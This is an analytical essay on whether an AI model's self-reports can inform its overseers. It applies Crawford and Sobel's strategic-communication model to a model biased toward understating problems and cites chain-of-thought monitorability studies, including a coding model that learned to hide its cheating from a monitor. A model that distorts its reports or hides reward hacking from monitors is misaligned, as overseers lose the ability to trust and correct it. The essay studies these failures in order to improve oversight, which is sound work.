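A model with aims of its own could leave things out of its report even if it had full access to its state and enough room to describe it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of situation in the economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their setup, a sender knows a fact, and a receiver acts on the sender's message without being able to check it. The two want slightly different actions.

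In Crawford and Sobel's main example, the fact is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, it stands for how serious a problem the model's state represents. The overseer wants to respond with exactly that strength, while the model's objective favors a response 0.05 weaker. (Their sender wants a higher number, but the mathematics is the same.) If the overseer believed every number, the model would subtract 0.05. The overseer would learn to add it back, the model would subtract more, and the exact numbers would lose their meaning.

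Broad categories can survive, because moving down a whole category would produce a weaker response than even the model wants. With a bias of $b$, there can be $N$ categories only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

For a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three categories and 1.2 with four, so at most three messages can have distinct meanings. They effectively mean "mild" for anything below 0.53, "moderate" up to 0.87, and "severe" above that. Three messages carry at most $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, and these carry 1.40 because they aren't equally likely. The overseer would learn no more about the number from a thousand-token report. With a bias of 0.005 there could be ten categories, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the reports would convey nothing.

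The communication model assumes a single exchange, a fixed bias both sides know, and no penalty for lying. The closest case in the experiments is the programming model that earned a reward for looking honest to a monitor and learned to hide its cheating. The injection experiments give no evidence that models denied an injection to gain something.

### When a longer report helps

More tokens can restore content that a model left out for lack of room. The best evidence comes from chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On a set of hard science questions, a combined score for completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training with a version of the information reward recovered 56 per cent of that loss while keeping 80 per cent of the saving in tokens, so part of the loss was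 due to how the model used its tokens.

A longer report may also help a reader who finds a shorter one ambiguous, because the model has room to define its terms, but length doesn't help much if the words have a private meaning. The version of the reward in *Monitorability Is Trainable* penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, which lowers the reward for inventing a new code. In a test on a model that had learned to hide its cheating, this version raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4 to 37 per cent, with false alarms at 4 per cent. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 55 per cent, but false alarms were 20 per cent.

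If the state doesn't contain the answer, no report on it can help, and the overseer has to look at other layers, other positions or the model's behaviour. If the state contains the answer but the model can't access it, extra tokens only give the model more room to guess. Either the model needs training or the overseer has to read the activations directly. Training can work well for injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections without false alarms and named 71.2 per cent of concepts they hadn't seen in training.

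The remedy for invented details is to accept "I can't tell" as an answer and to score reports against known cases. If the model's reports are biased, they need independent checks, such as probes or experiments on its behaviour. If an overseer can verify even some of the answers and penalise false ones, the model has less to gain from distorting the rest.

Researchers can train and score self-reports only on properties whose true values they already know, but overseers most need reports on properties whose values they don't know. Plunkett and colleagues found that reports on untrained preferences also improved, which is some evidence that accuracy can carry over. But those preferences were still about things like flats and cereals, and the researchers could check the reports against the models' choices.
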